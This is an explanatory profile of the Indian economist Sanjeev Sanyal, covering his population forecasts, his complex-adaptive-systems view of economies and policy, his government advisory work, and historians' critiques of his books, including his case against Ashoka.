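# Sanjeev Sanyal: from Deutsche Bank strategist to economic adviser and writer on AI regulation

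## Where did Sanyal study, and what did he do at Deutsche Bank?

Sanjeev Sanyal is an Indian economist and popular historian who sits on the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister (EAC-PM), which advises India's head of government but cannot make rules. In January 2024 he co-wrote a working paper that proposes regulating artificial intelligence as a complex adaptive system, a concept he had already applied to economies and cities. The proposal gets attention largely because of his position. Jha (2026), in *PM reviews economic roadmap*, lists him as one of the council's three full-time members, and the council may advise the Prime Minister without being asked.

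Sanyal grew up in Kolkata in the 1980s, when Communists governed West Bengal, and took his first degree, in economics, at Shri Ram College of Commerce in Delhi. He then went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, according to his official biography, EAC-PM's *Shri Sanjeev Sanyal*. The alumni profile from St John's College, Oxford, *Sanjeev Sanyal*, lists a BA in philosophy, politics and economics beside 1992 and an MSc in economics beside 1994. These are more likely the years he started each course than the years he graduated, because The Globalist's author page, *Sanjeev Sanyal*, dates his Rhodes scholarship from 1992 to 1995, long enough for a two-year second BA and a one-year master's.

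In October 2015 he linked his economic views to this period, telling the business magazine Fortune India that he had seen socialist planning hurt both India and Kolkata. He also said he belonged to the first generation of adults after the liberalisation of 1991, when a crisis forced the government to loosen its controls on the economy. The experience left him "suspicious of rigid planning", a view that recurs in nearly everything described below.

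He started work in financial markets in the mid-1990s. He was Deutsche Bank's chief economist for South and South-East Asia, covering India, Indonesia and the Philippines among other countries, until the end of 2008, when he left to travel around India and research a book, *Land of the Seven Rivers*. He rejoined the bank at the beginning of 2011 and worked from Singapore as its global strategist, with the rank of managing director, a senior grade that many people at an investment bank hold. He resigned in 2015.

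Sources often misstate how long he worked at the bank. EAC-PM credits him with over two decades in international financial markets overall. Business Standard's *Sanjeev Sanyal* turns this into two decades as Deutsche Bank's global strategist, a post he held for a little under five years.

### What a global strategist does

A strategist at an investment bank writes research for the bank's clients, mostly money managers, about how large trends may affect shares, bonds and currencies. Sanyal described his own job more loosely. "I am an internal think tank," he told Fortune India, and gave population, geopolitics and the chance of the yuan replacing the dollar as typical subjects. He wrote two series of reports, *The Wide Angle* and *The Random Walk*, according to the World Economic Forum's *Sanjeev Sanyal*.

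The first issue of *The Wide Angle*, dated 13 May 2011, was about population. In *The End of Population Growth*, Sanyal (2011) forecast that the world's population would peak at around 9 billion in the 2050s. Ten days earlier, the United Nations had projected that it would reach 9.3 billion in 2050 and more than 10 billion by the end of the century.

His argument starts from the replacement rate, the number of births per woman at which each generation replaces itself. The usual figure is 2.1. In poorer countries, more children die young and more women die in childbirth, so replacement takes more births, and Sanyal put the global rate a little above 2.3. World fertility was therefore closer to the replacement rate than the usual figure would suggest.

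Next he adjusted fertility for missing women. China's census suggested 118.6 newborn boys for every 100 girls, where the natural ratio is about 105. Since only women give birth, a country short of girls has less capacity to reproduce than its fertility rate implies, so Sanyal cut China's rate from 1.8 to about 1.5. The imbalance at birth alone would lower 1.8 only to about 1.7, so either he made another correction or he started from a lower number. For the world he arrived at about 2.4, already almost at replacement. He expected global fertility to fall below replacement by the early 2020s. The population would keep growing for a few decades after that, because people were living longer and the large generations already born had not yet had children.

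In 2013 the UN raised its projection for 2100 to 10.9 billion, with no peak in sight, mainly because African fertility was falling more slowly than it had expected. Sanyal responded that September with a second report, which forecast a peak of 8.7 billion in 2055 and a decline to 8 billion by 2100, according to the summary reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Predictions of a Rogue Demographer*. Both forecasts depended a good deal on Africa. In Nigeria, where women were having about six children each, Sanyal expected 521 million people by the end of the century and the UN expected 914 million, according to The New York Times' *Population Growth Forecast From the U.N. May Be Too High* (2013).

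The demographer John Weeks (2013) wrote in *When Deutsche Bank Talks About Fertility Rates, Should We Listen?* that he wouldn't bet on Sanyal being right, since the UN employed highly qualified experts and neither Sanyal nor his bank had any visible background in the field. That is a sensible reason for an outsider to lean towards the UN, but Weeks didn't address Sanyal's argument about replacement rates and missing women.

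Sanyal's 2013 report forecast that world fertility would fall to the replacement rate by 2025, according to Business Insider's *DEUTSCHE BANK*. Thirteen years later, the forecast looks rather good. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick now think that humanity probably slipped below replacement in 2026, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). In their model, world population peaks in 2056, three decades before the UN's date, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). The peak would be 9 billion, against about 10.3 billion in the UN's 2024 projection, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

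Similar results from two models don't settle what will happen in the 2050s, and the 8.7 billion figure may well prove too low. But the UN's projections have moved somewhat closer to Sanyal's since 2013, when it projected no population peak before 2100.

Sanyal's other contrarian argument of these years was that governments should accept global imbalances, the large trade surpluses of some countries and large deficits of others, and manage the distortions they cause. Economists commonly treat these imbalances as a problem to fix. In a November 2014 column he went further and argued that they might be necessary to revive the world economy, as the list of his articles in Project Syndicate's *Sanjeev Sanyal* records. Part of this follows from arithmetic, since the world's surpluses and deficits have to cancel out, and one country can export more than it imports only if others import more than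 they export. Managing the distortions is harder. Many economists hold that foreign savings pouring into the United States helped to inflate its housing bubble before 2008, and anyone who favors tolerating imbalances has to explain how to prevent that from happening again.

### Cities and the environment

Sanyal also worked on environmental accounting, which had little to do with his job at the bank. In 2004 he and the environmental economist Pavan Sukhdev set up the Green Indian States Trust (GIST), a think tank on the subject. When a company fells a forest and sells the timber, gross domestic product (GDP) rises by the value of the timber, with no deduction for the lost forest. One of the trust's first projects was to persuade policymakers to replace GDP with a measure that accounts for such changes, and Sanyal argued for an "environmentally adjusted GDP" in *The Economic Times* in 2009.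 By 2015 he had moved on from the project.

He has been interested in cities for longer. In 2007 he won an Eisenhower Fellowship, which is for mid-career professionals, for his work on urban systems. According to St John's College, Oxford, he has strongly advocated walkability and letting cities evolve organically. In 2016, after leaving the bank and before joining the Indian government, he served on the Future City Sub-Committee, according to Rupa Publications' *Sanjeev Sanyal*. The Singapore government had set up this group to work out a long-term vision for the city-state. The appointment is slightly odd because Sanyal is a critic of master plans and Singapore is one of the most thoroughly planned cities in the world.

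He returned to the subject in August 2026, when he called Kolkata the best bet to anchor growth in eastern India and suggested connecting it with Bhubaneswar, Ranchi, Guwahati and Patna to form a wider urban network, according to Business Today's *BT India @ 100* (2026).

### Complex adaptive systems

Fortune India asked Sanyal how a financial economist came to write about geography, environmental policy and urban design. He answered that he was really writing about complex adaptive systems each time. Such a system has many parts that adjust to one another, so nobody can predict its overall behaviour from the parts alone. Markets, cities and ecosystems are the usual examples.

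Such systems have feedback, where an effect acts back on its own cause. They also show emergence, where the whole behaves in ways that none of its parts do. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it is driving forwards. These systems can also be sensitive to small changes, so that two situations that look almost identical at the start end up very different.

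Suppose a leveraged fund holds shares worth 100, funded by 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its own money, or equity. Its assets are then ten times its equity, and its lenders do not allow a higher ratio. Sanyal would later look to finance for a comparison with AI.

Now the shares fall by 5%. The assets are worth 95, the debt is still 90, and the equity has halved to 5, so the fund's assets are nineteen times its equity. With equity of 5 it may hold only 50 in shares, so it has to sell 45, nearly half of what it owns, and use the money to repay debt.

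The forced sale equals assets × fall × (leverage − 1), which here is 100 × 0.05 × 9 = 45. A fund with no borrowing has a leverage of 1, so it doesn't need to sell anything.

The sale of 45 creates feedback by pushing the price down further. In a simplified example, a row of identical funds all hold the same shares, and each fund reacts only to the latest fall in price. If selling 45 lowers the price by 4%, the second fund must sell 36. That lowers the price by 3.2%, so the third fund sells about 29, and the sales keep shrinking. If selling 45 lowers the price by 6% instead, the second fund must sell 54, the third about 65 and the fourth about 78. The fourth fund's sale lowers the price by more than 10%, which bankrupts the fifth fund.

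The two cases differ only in whether the first sale moves the price by 4% or by 6%. In both, every fund followed the same prudent rule, and none wanted a crash. An inspector who examined any one fund would learn how much it must sell after a given fall, but not which outcome was coming, because that depends on who else owns the shares and how easily the market absorbs a sale.

Sanyal used this way of thinking mainly to argue against planners and economists who believe in equilibrium. He wrote that mainstream economists worry about global imbalances partly because they "remain endearingly loyal" to the idea of equilibrium, a state of rest to which an economy naturally returns. He regarded this idea as a leftover from Newtonian physics, which pictured the world as a predictable machine. He thought planners make a similar mistake when they treat an economy as a closed system that they can steer.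 He said the socialist model India followed in the decades after independence could never have succeeded, however well the government had carried it out.

Sanyal's population forecasts fit less comfortably with his view that complex systems defy prediction than he seems to have thought, since they included a figure for the year 2100. He defended them by saying that the UN's experts were the ones extrapolating in straight lines. They projected both rapid urbanisation and persistently high birth rates, he said, although moving to cities is one of the things that leads people to have fewer children. This is a good objection, based on how the parts of a system affect one another. It shows that the UN's figures were inconsistent, but it gives no special reason to trust his own figure of 8.7 billion.

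Sanyal's list of intellectual ancestors is also mixed. The economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper belong on it, since Hayek argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and Popper attacked attempts to redesign whole societies from a blueprint. But Sanyal also counted Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as part of the theory. That principle limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. It doesn't involve parts that adapt to one another, and is at most a loose analogy. Sanyal found the same philosophy in the Rig Veda, the oldest of the Hindu scriptures.

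Sanyal's example of failed city planning was Chandigarh, the northern Indian city that the architect Le Corbusier designed after independence. Le Corbusier thought of cities as machines for living in, and Sanyal complained that such a plan leaves a city no room to grow in ways its designer didn't foresee. He contrasted it with Gurgaon, on the edge of Delhi. He said new industries settled there rather than in the capital because the planners of the 1960s could not have predicted those industries and had made no place for them. He still saw a role for the state. In 2015, his two priorities for the government were to reform the legal system, so that contracts would be enforced, and to change how India builds its cities.

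The two cities are limited evidence, because Sanyal chose them after everyone could see how they had turned out. Gurgaon has plenty of offices, but it is also notorious for flooded roads and for developers having to arrange their own power and sewerage. Sanyal also told Fortune India that the country had "not added a successful new city since Independence", so it is hard to say what Gurgaon is an example of. Reuben Abraham, who ran the IDFC Institute in Mumbai, thought Sanyal's real contribution was to bring economics into Indian debates about cities at all, since people move to cities for work and not for the parks. Abraham was not a neutral judge, because Sanyal was a fellow of his institute, but the evidence supports this modest claim better than it supports a general theory of why planned cities fail.

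## What has he done in government since 2017?

Sanyal joined India's Finance Ministry in February 2017 as Principal Economic Adviser and held the post for five years. People easily confuse it with the more prominent post of Chief Economic Adviser, who is the ministry's leading economist and, according to Business Standard, the principal author of the Economic Survey, a yearly report on the Indian economy released just before the budget. The Principal Economic Adviser is a senior economist who contributes to the Survey, which someone else usually signs.

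Sanyal helped prepare six Surveys, from the second volume of the 2016-17 Survey to the 2021-22 Survey. For most of that time the Chief Economic Adviser was either Arvind Subramanian or Krishnamurthy Subramanian, so the six do not necessarily all reflect Sanyal's views.

From 2017 to 2022 he also co-chaired the G20's Framework Working Group, in which officials from the largest economies try to coordinate their economic policies. The role was slightly odd for him, because the G20 launched the framework in 2009 largely to reduce the global imbalances that he thought governments should accept. An older EAC-PM biography describes him as one of the main architects of the G20's action plan for Covid-19. This may overstate his role, since official biographies tend to be generous and many governments negotiated the plan, but a co-chair of this group would have been close to the drafting.

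### The "agile" Survey

The last of the six Surveys is the one that shows what Sanyal thinks. The Principal Economic Adviser and other officials prepared it because the post of Chief Economic Adviser was vacant, as Financial Express reported in *Economic Survey May Peg FY23 Growth At Around 9* (2022). The government named a new Chief Economic Adviser only three days before publication. Sanyal signed the preface and the acknowledgement. He called the document a team effort and thanked about forty colleagues by name, but the preface reads very much like his other writing.

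In that preface to the Ministry of Finance's *Economic Survey 2021-22* (2022), he contrasted two approaches to policy, using terms from software development. In a "Waterfall" approach, officials analyse a problem, draw up a detailed plan and then carry it out. His examples were five-year plans and "rigid urban master-plans", and he cited Hayek against them. In an "Agile" approach, officials take a small step, look at what happened and adjust. They still plan, but mainly to think through scenarios and find out who is vulnerable.

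The Survey presents India's response to the pandemic as an example. The government followed what India's Ministry of Finance called a barbell strategy, after the investment practice of combining two very different positions to cope with extreme uncertainty. It provided safety nets: food for the poor, emergency credit for small businesses and a suspension of the insolvency law. It also introduced a series of economic packages that officials could change as information came in. The strategy needs both parts, because adjusting quickly doesn't protect anyone from a shock that nobody foresaw.

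The information came from eighty indicators that are available quickly, such as electricity use, road tolls and tax collections. Officials were supposed to revise their beliefs with each new reading, which the ministry called Bayesian updating. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that demand is collapsing. Electricity use then drops, which happens in 80% of collapses but also in 20% of normal periods. The chance of a collapse rises to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%. If toll collections also drop and are equally informative, the chance rises to about 87%.

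The second step is valid only if the two indicators are independent given the state of demand, and often they aren't. A lockdown empties the roads and shuts the factories on the same day, so the second drop adds little information to the first. Eighty indicators that move together contain far less information than eighty independent ones, and officials who forget this will become too confident.

In *Waterfall vs Agile* (Conversable Economist, 2022), the economist Timothy Taylor wasn't sure that the names were appealing or intuitive, but thought the greater emphasis on real-time data was an important shift. That seems right. The claim that the approach worked is harder to accept, since India's Ministry of Finance was assessing its own government. By the figures in its opening chapter, *State of the Economy*, output fell 7.3% in 2020-21 and was expected to grow 9.2% the next year, which would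 leave it only 1.3% above its pre-pandemic level. These figures don't show how a different approach would have done, and other countries also revised their relief measures as they went along. The most drastic Indian decision of the period, the national lockdown of March 2020, was a large step taken with about four hours' notice.

The preface also applies the idea very broadly. Sanyal wrote that privatisation, inflation targeting, health insurance for the poor, infrastructure spending and much else were all ways to guard against an uncertain future or profit from it. Because the idea fits so many policies, it is little help in choosing between them.

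The same Survey forecast that the economy would grow by 8.0% to 8.5% in 2022-23, assuming oil at $70 to $75 a barrel. Russia invaded Ukraine less than four weeks after publication, and oil rose above $100. The government's provisional estimate of growth for the year was 7.2%. This miss supports the argument in Sanyal's preface better than the evidence he gave there.

### The Prime Minister's council

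In February 2022 Sanyal moved to the EAC-PM with the rank of Secretary, the grade of a civil servant who runs a government department, though he doesn't run one. The council has no basis in the constitution and isn't permanent. It lapsed when the government changed in 2014, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi set it up again in 2017.

In June 2026 the economist S. Mahendra Dev chaired the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister, according to Jha. The full-time members besides Sanyal were the economist Shamika Ravi and Sanjay Kumar Mishra, a former head of the agency that investigates financial crime. Eleven other members were part-time, several of them from banks and investment firms.

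The council studies questions the Prime Minister refers to it, gives its views on the wider economy and takes on other tasks at his request. It can't run a programme or overrule a ministry. Modi chaired a meeting that June on the crisis in West Asia and possible reforms, but no specific decision followed. Jha calls the council independent, but the government chooses its members. In 2019 it left out Ravi and another economist, Rathin Roy, after both raised concerns about the economy, though Ravi later returned.

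Members therefore have influence only if they persuade someone. Sanyal has access to decision-makers, and newspapers report what he says, but his speeches and working papers, including the one on AI, are not government policy.

### A process reform: patents

Much of his advice concerns process reform, his term for small, detailed changes to administrative rules rather than large changes of policy. In August 2022, for example, he and his colleague Aakanksha Arora published a working paper on why India took so long to grant patents. An application took 58 months on average, compared with about 20 in China. India's patent office had about 860 people examining and deciding applications, while China's had more than 13,000.

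Some of the delay came from the procedure. The office doesn't examine an invention until the applicant asks it to, and applicants could wait up to 48 months before asking. An examiner then raises objections, the applicant answers them, and the controller, a more senior official, decides. Sanyal and Arora recommended more staff and fixed deadlines. In March 2024 the government cut the time limit for requesting an examination from 48 months to 31.

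The number of patents granted rose from about 30,000 in 2021-22 to more than 100,000 in 2023-24. The new limit can't explain the increase, because it took effect only about two weeks before that financial year ended. The office must have been deciding old applications faster. Sanyal and Arora may have helped by drawing attention to the backlog, though it is hard to say how much. The number of grants also doesn't show whether examiners were still checking applications properly.

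### The courts and the "99-1 problem"

On 20 September 2025 Sanyal told a conference of company lawyers that the judicial system was the "single biggest hurdle" to India becoming a developed country by 2047, the government's target date. Two Supreme Court judges were in the audience. According to The Tribune, his main complaint was that India can't enforce contracts or deliver justice on time. He added that the country had only 20 to 25 years to benefit from its young population before it aged like Japan and Europe.

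He argued that slow courts lead to bad regulation through what he called the 99-1 problem. Perhaps 1% of people will misuse a simple rule. Because the courts can't deal with them quickly, officials add conditions to the rule to stop them in advance, and the other 99% have to comply with those conditions too.

Suppose that 1% of firms would each cheat the government out of 100,000 rupees, and that extra paperwork for every firm would prevent it. The paperwork would save 100,000 rupees per hundred firms, so it is worth having only if it costs each firm less than 1,000 rupees. If the courts could quickly recover 80% of the money, the paperwork would save only 20,000 rupees per hundred firms, and would have to cost each firm less than 200 rupees. In general, a preventive rule should cost each user at most p × H × (1 − r), where p is the share of users who would cheat, H is the harm each of them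 does, and r is the share of that harm the courts can undo.

Worse courts therefore justify heavier rules, but this argument only works for harm that a court can undo. A court can't bring back people killed when a bridge collapses, so even a country with excellent courts would want to inspect its bridges beforehand.

Sanyal then criticized the legal profession. He compared its hierarchy to a medieval guild and objected to long court vacations and colonial habits such as addressing judges as "my lord". He also criticized a rule that makes parties try mediation before filing many commercial lawsuits, saying that mediation fails 98% to 99% of the time, according to a summary of the speech.

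Lawyers replied within days. Sakal Bhushan's *Judiciary as a “hurdle”?*, in Bar and Bench, said the remark lacked balance and accuracy and overlooked how hard judges work on their overflowing caseloads. Nakul Dewan's *Courting controversy*, also in Bar and Bench, compared Sanyal's proposals to abolishing nightfall "as a cure for darkness". Vikas Singh, the president of the Supreme Court Bar Association, said in NDTV's *PM adviser Sanjeev Sanyal criticises higher courts* that judges and lawyers need the vacations to manage a heavy workload.

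In *The Calamitous Miseducation Of Sanjeev Sanyal*, published on Live Law, the senior advocate Santosh Paul (2025) quoted Adam Smith's warning that without justice society would "crumble into atoms". The quotation would also support Sanyal's complaint that people wait too long for justice. Hindustan Times (2025) reported that some people called for contempt proceedings against him.

His critics had a better argument when they accused him of sparing the government and Parliament, which pass badly drafted laws, leave courts short of judges and buildings, and clog them with the state's own lawsuits. Shorter court vacations wouldn't fix any of these problems. Most of India's roughly 50 million pending cases are also in the district courts, which have shorter vacations than the higher courts Sanyal was criticising.

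He is plainly right about delay. The World Bank estimated in its last *Doing Business* report that enforcing a commercial contract in India took 1,445 days, or nearly four years. Showing that this is the *single biggest* hurdle would require comparing it with India's problems in schooling, land and labour, which the speech did not attempt.

In October 2025 The Indian Express published a reply arguing that the problem was the system, not mediation. At the more generous end of Sanyal's figure, 2 of every 100 disputes settle. The law allows three months for mediation, so the other 98 could lose up to 294 months between them, or about twelve years for each settlement. Few commercial lawsuits last that long, even in India. Less time is lost when mediation ends early because the other side doesn't turn up, and better mediators might settle more disputes. Still, if his figure is roughly correct,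 the compulsory step wastes more time than it saves and burdens nearly everyone to help a few.

### Pune and Kolkata

Sanyal has also been chancellor of the Gokhale Institute of Politics and Economics, a university in Pune, since October 2024. The institute removed him in April 2025 but reinstated him a few days later, blaming a "lack of communication".

In May 2026 newspapers reported that the Bharatiya Janata Party, Modi's party, might make Sanyal finance minister of West Bengal, the state he grew up in. The Telegraph of Kolkata called him the frontrunner. Unlike an adviser, a finance minister writes a budget and has to defend it. Sanyal wasn't a member of the state assembly, but the Indian constitution lets an outsider serve as a minister for up to six months before winning a seat. In June the post went to Swapan Dasgupta, a journalist turned politician who had run a literary festival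 with Sanyal at Delhi University three years earlier.

Sanyal stayed in Delhi, and as of December 2026 EAC-PM still lists him as a member. In October 2026 he argued for caution about growth, according to Business Today's *Sanjeev Sanyal warns* (2026). He said that chasing growth above 7% could push inflation past 6%, and that good times would come but "we have to be around unscathed" to take advantage of them.

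## What do his books argue, and how have historians judged them?

Sanyal published his first book, *The Indian Renaissance*, in 2008, while still at Deutsche Bank. He argued that Indian civilisation declined for about a thousand years because it closed itself to innovation and new ideas, according to a reader's summary in The Sunday Posts' *Indian Renaissance* (2008). The recovery started in nineteenth-century Bengal but grew strong only after the liberalisation of 1991.

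Sanyal's single explanation for a thousand years of Indian decline, a loss of openness, fits the economic historian Angus Maddison's rough estimates badly. Maddison put India's share of world output at about 29% in the year 1000, 24% in 1700 and 4% in 1950. Most of the fall therefore came after 1700, while Europe and America were industrialising, and much of it came under British rule, when India was quite open to foreign trade, though not by choice. These figures don't refute Sanyal, because he meant openness to ideas as well as to trade.

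### The economy as a machine

In his account of the twentieth century, Sanyal is most critical of Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, and P. C. Mahalanobis, the statistician behind the five-year plan that began in 1956. He accuses them of treating the economy as a "mechanical toy" and leaving little room for private enterprise.

Mahalanobis's model divides investment between factories that make machines and factories that make consumer goods. If a share k of investment goes into machine-making, and each rupee invested adds b rupees to yearly output, then investment grows at a yearly rate of k × b. Consumption rises each year by (1 − k) × b × that year's investment.

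Suppose India invests 100 this year and b is 0.3. If a third of the money goes into machine-making, investment grows by 10% a year and consumption rises by 20 in the first year. If two thirds goes into machine-making, investment grows by 20% a year but consumption rises by only 10 in the first year. Consumption is lower under the second plan than under the first for thirteen years, and higher from the fourteenth.

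Sanyal's complaint is fair as a description of the model, in which the planner controls one variable and b stays at 0.3 however people respond to the plan. In a real economy, b depends on whether managers have a reason to run their factories well and whether newcomers with better ideas can get licences to compete. Mahalanobis also assumed that India would have to make its own machines, which rules out exporting cloth to pay for imported ones.

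It is less clear how much damage the planners did. The economy grew by about 4% a year under Nehru, compared with roughly 1% in the last decades of British rule, and growth picked up again in the 1980s, before the liberalisation that Sanyal celebrates. He also compared India with China and the fast-growing economies of East Asia, as INSEAD Knowledge noted in its review. But that comparison is better evidence against closing an economy than against planning one, because South Korea also had five-year plans and its government told banks which industries to lend to. Unlike India, it pushed its companies into export markets, where they quickly found out if their products were no good.

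### History as a complex adaptive system

*Land of the Seven Rivers* (2012) is a history of India that Indica Today described as tied to the country's geography. *The Ocean of Churn* (2016) takes a similar approach to the lands around the Indian Ocean. (Booklists often give 2013 and 2017, the dates of later editions.) Sanyal complained to Deccan Herald that Indian textbooks present everything from Delhi's point of view. He said they cover obscure dynasties that ruled there but skip the sailors of Odisha, on the east coast, and India's long ties with South-East Asia. He compared this to a history of Europe without Athens, Venice or the Vikings.

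Sanyal told Charuchandra (2016), in *Wave Theory*, that *The Ocean of Churn* was the first book in which he spelled out the idea of complex adaptive systems. He had been reluctant to burden general readers with it in his earlier books. In *The Ocean of Churn*, he counted the English language, common law and "arguably the Hindu religion" among such systems. He contrasted this view with Marxist history, which he compared to a Victorian steam engine running along a fixed track.

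One of his stories illustrates the idea with a king whose rise no law of history would have predicted. In the eighth century, the Pallava kingdom in southern India was left without an heir and invited a twelve-year-old from a distant branch of the family in South-East Asia to be king. The boy succeeded, and ruled as Nandi Varman II.

*India in the Age of Ideas* (2018) collects 66 essays written since 2006, according to the magazine Swarajya. The Rhodes Trust's library entry for Sanyal (2018) describes the book as drawing on complex adaptive systems, the Austrian school of economics (Hayek's school) and ancient Indian texts. In *Revolutionaries* (2023), Sanyal argues that the Indians who took up arms against the British were a connected movement with a long-term strategy rather than isolated brave individuals, and that standard histories give Gandhi's non-violent campaign too much of the credit.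 He is not a disinterested party, since one of the leading revolutionaries, Sachindra Nath Sanyal, was his great-uncle.

But a historian can accept all of this about complex systems and still not know which sources to believe. In *The Ocean of Churn* Sanyal dismissed the old theory that Aryan invaders entered India in ancient times, citing a "plethora of genetic and other evidence" against it. In 2019 geneticists studying ancient DNA found that people from the Eurasian steppe moved into South Asia between about 2000 and 1500 BC. A migration isn't an invasion, so he may still be right to reject that word, but the genetic evidence no longer supports him as firmly.

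### The case against Ashoka

Ashoka ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the third century BC. In the usual account, he conquered Kalinga, in what is now Odisha, was horrified by the slaughter, became a Buddhist and gave up war. The main evidence is Rock Edict XIII, an inscription recording that 150,000 people were deported and at least 100,000 killed. In the translation quoted in Frontline, Ashoka calls such suffering "highly painful and unbearable". The founders of independent India put his lions on the state emblem and his wheel on the flag, so an attack on Ashoka is partly an attack on them.

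Sanyal made his case against Ashoka in *Ashoka, The Not So Great*, a November 2015 article for Swarajya, and again in *The Ocean of Churn*. He began by arguing that Ashoka became a Buddhist more than two years before he invaded Kalinga in about 262 BC, citing a group of shorter inscriptions called the minor rock edicts. If so, remorse over Kalinga can't have converted him.

This is a good argument, but less secure than Sanyal made it sound. In those edicts Ashoka says how long he has been a Buddhist but not which year of his reign it is, so the order of events depends on when one dates the edicts. Historians had not hidden the problem, either. Romila Thapar, whose 1961 book laid the foundation for the modern study of Ashoka, also disputed that he converted suddenly soon after the war, according to ThePrint's *Making Ashoka Great Again. New book picks up where Romila Thapar left*.

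Sanyal also pointed out that Ashoka had his regret carved in places far from Kalinga, such as Shahbazgarhi in present-day Pakistan, but left it out of his inscriptions in Odisha. Ashoka never offered to free the captives, and in the same edict he warned the forest tribes that he still had the power to punish them "in spite of his repentance". Sanyal concluded that the edicts were propaganda meant to counter his reputation for cruelty.

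The omission is real, and it's the best detail in the article, but it has more than one explanation. A king who wanted to calm a conquered province might well decide not to remind people there how many of their relatives he had killed. In Odisha, Ashoka instead put up edicts in which he called all men his children and told his officials not to imprison people unjustly. Those could be propaganda too, but they aren't what one would expect from a ruler who didn't care what the Kalingans thought of him.

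Sanyal also offered a motive for the war, though he called it a guess. Ashoka had seized the throne after his father's death and fought a four-year civil war against his half-brothers, killing ninety-nine of them according to Buddhist texts. Sanyal suggested that Kalinga was already a province or vassal of the empire and had backed the losing side. A historian pointed out in The Wire that the only evidence for the conquest is Ashoka's own edict. In it, the king writes of conquering "unconquered land", which counts against Sanyal's guess unless Ashoka was lying.

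Sanyal's gravest charge against Ashoka is that he kept killing after his supposed change of heart. The charge comes from the *Ashokavadana*, a Buddhist account of Ashoka's life. In one story, he has 18,000 Ajivikas, members of a rival sect, put to death in Bengal. In another, he offers a gold coin for the head of every Jain and stops only when someone kills Ashoka's brother by mistake. Sanyal called the first massacre genocide and compared the second to modern attacks on cartoonists.

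Sanyal anticipated the objection that later Buddhist writers had made the stories up, and conceded that they might have. But he said his version used exactly the same texts as the flattering one, so readers should be equally sceptical of both.

Sanyal's argument fails because the two versions depend on different texts. Ashoka's regret comes from an inscription that he put up himself, and the Buddhist texts don't mention the Kalinga war, according to ThePrint. The massacres come from the *Ashokavadana*, which monks compiled some four centuries after his death. (Sanyal called it a Pali text, but it is in Sanskrit.) Rejecting that book would remove the evidence for the massacres but not for the regret. The monks also had a reason to exaggerate, because a more wicked king made the religion that reformed him more impressive.

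Better evidence suggests that Ashoka favoured the Ajivikas. He gave them caves in the Barabar hills in Bihar, and the dedications are still on the walls. He could have favoured the sect in one year and slaughtered its members in another, but a legend alone is not enough evidence for that.

Sanyal concluded that Ashoka was a cruel and unpopular usurper who presided over the break-up of a well-run empire. He thought Nehru's generation had built up Ashoka's legend to give socialism an Indian precedent, since Ashoka had compared his officials to nurses looking after a child. Sanyal compared another group of Ashoka's officials, who were meant to promote good conduct, to "religious police". He preferred the *Arthashastra*, an ancient treatise on government, which he read as an argument for a strong but limited state. This is an odd choice, because the state in the *Arthashastra* runs mines, regulates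 prices and has superintendents for liquor and almost everything else.

Sanyal was right that Ashoka never renounced force. In a biography published seven years after *The Ocean of Churn*, the Sanskrit scholar Patrick Olivelle called Ashoka "a penitent but not a pacifist", who regretted the carnage but not the conquest. But Sanyal didn't show that the regret was fake, and he fell far short of showing that Ashoka committed genocide.

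### Critics and admirers

Most historians ignored the books at first. In September 2021 Meera Visvanathan, a historian of ancient India, examined them at length in *Against History*, published in The Caravan, and called Sanyal a key proponent of new histories. By then he was a senior official, and a parliamentary committee was asking the public how to correct school textbooks.

Her main complaint was that he treated edicts, legends and chronicles alike, without practising source criticism, which means asking who produced a text, when and for what purpose before using it as evidence. She also objected that he took the *Arthashastra* for a manual of Ashoka's dynasty, when scholars now think that several authors wrote it later, and that he kept telling people to return to primary sources while citing mostly secondary ones. The footnotes to the Ashoka article, still on Swarajya's site, support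 this last objection. They list a popular biography (twice), a textbook and an English translation of the *Ashokavadana*. Those sources would be adequate for an ordinary magazine article, but not for one in which Sanyal accuses historians of hiding evidence.

Rohan D'Souza, a historian at Kyoto University, endorsed Visvanathan's essay that October in The Wire and called Sanyal's work "pseudo-history", his term for history that starts from a supposed conspiracy of leftist historians, never reviews their work, and appears on social media rather than in academic journals. D'Souza stressed that Visvanathan has a doctorate in history and Sanyal doesn't. Like John Weeks's scepticism about the population forecasts, this is a reason for an outsider to be careful, but it doesn't identify a mistake. D'Souza didn't examine any of Sanyal's arguments himself.

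R. Mahalakshmi, a historian at Jawaharlal Nehru University, discussed Sanyal briefly in a Frontline review of another writer's book about the inscriptions. She wrote that he lacked "contextual understanding" and suspected that the urge to demolish Ashoka came from outside scholarship. She also wrote that Sanyal portrayed Ashoka as promoting Buddhism at the expense of the Brahmanical tradition. In the 2015 article, at least, Sanyal argued nearly the opposite. He wrote that Ashoka respected Brahmins and avoided conflict with mainstream Hindus, and that his victims were Jains and Ajivikas.

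Reviewers in the general press had been kinder when *The Ocean of Churn* came out. The popular historian Manu Pillai, in Open Magazine's *Rim of Life* (2016), called it a delightful introduction and welcomed its scepticism about Ashoka, though the word "genocide" made him uncomfortable. He expected scholars to object to other claims, such as Sanyal's view that the Rig Veda came from the Harappans, who built the cities of the Indus valley. The anthropologist Shiv Visvanathan also liked the book and, in The Hindu's *At sea level* (2016), praised Sanyal as an amateur who "rushes in where historians refuse to tread". Neither he nor Pillai vouched for the book's details. A third reviewer, in Business Standard's *Shallow dive in the Indian Ocean*, enjoyed the chapters on continents and early migration but thought Sanyal formed his theories first and then looked for evidence to support them.

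Sanyal replies that his critics rely on authority. He told Deccan Herald that "quoting authority is no substitute" for looking at the primary evidence again, and he told Charuchandra that he would update his views if new evidence turned up. He also defended folk traditions as a source of clues that other evidence can confirm. His book gives the example of the Onge and Jarawa people of the Andaman Islands, who survived the 2004 tsunami almost unharmed because they followed an old tradition of heading for higher ground whenever the earth shook. The tsunami provided a way to check that tradition, but there is no such check on the account of the 18,000 Ajivikas.

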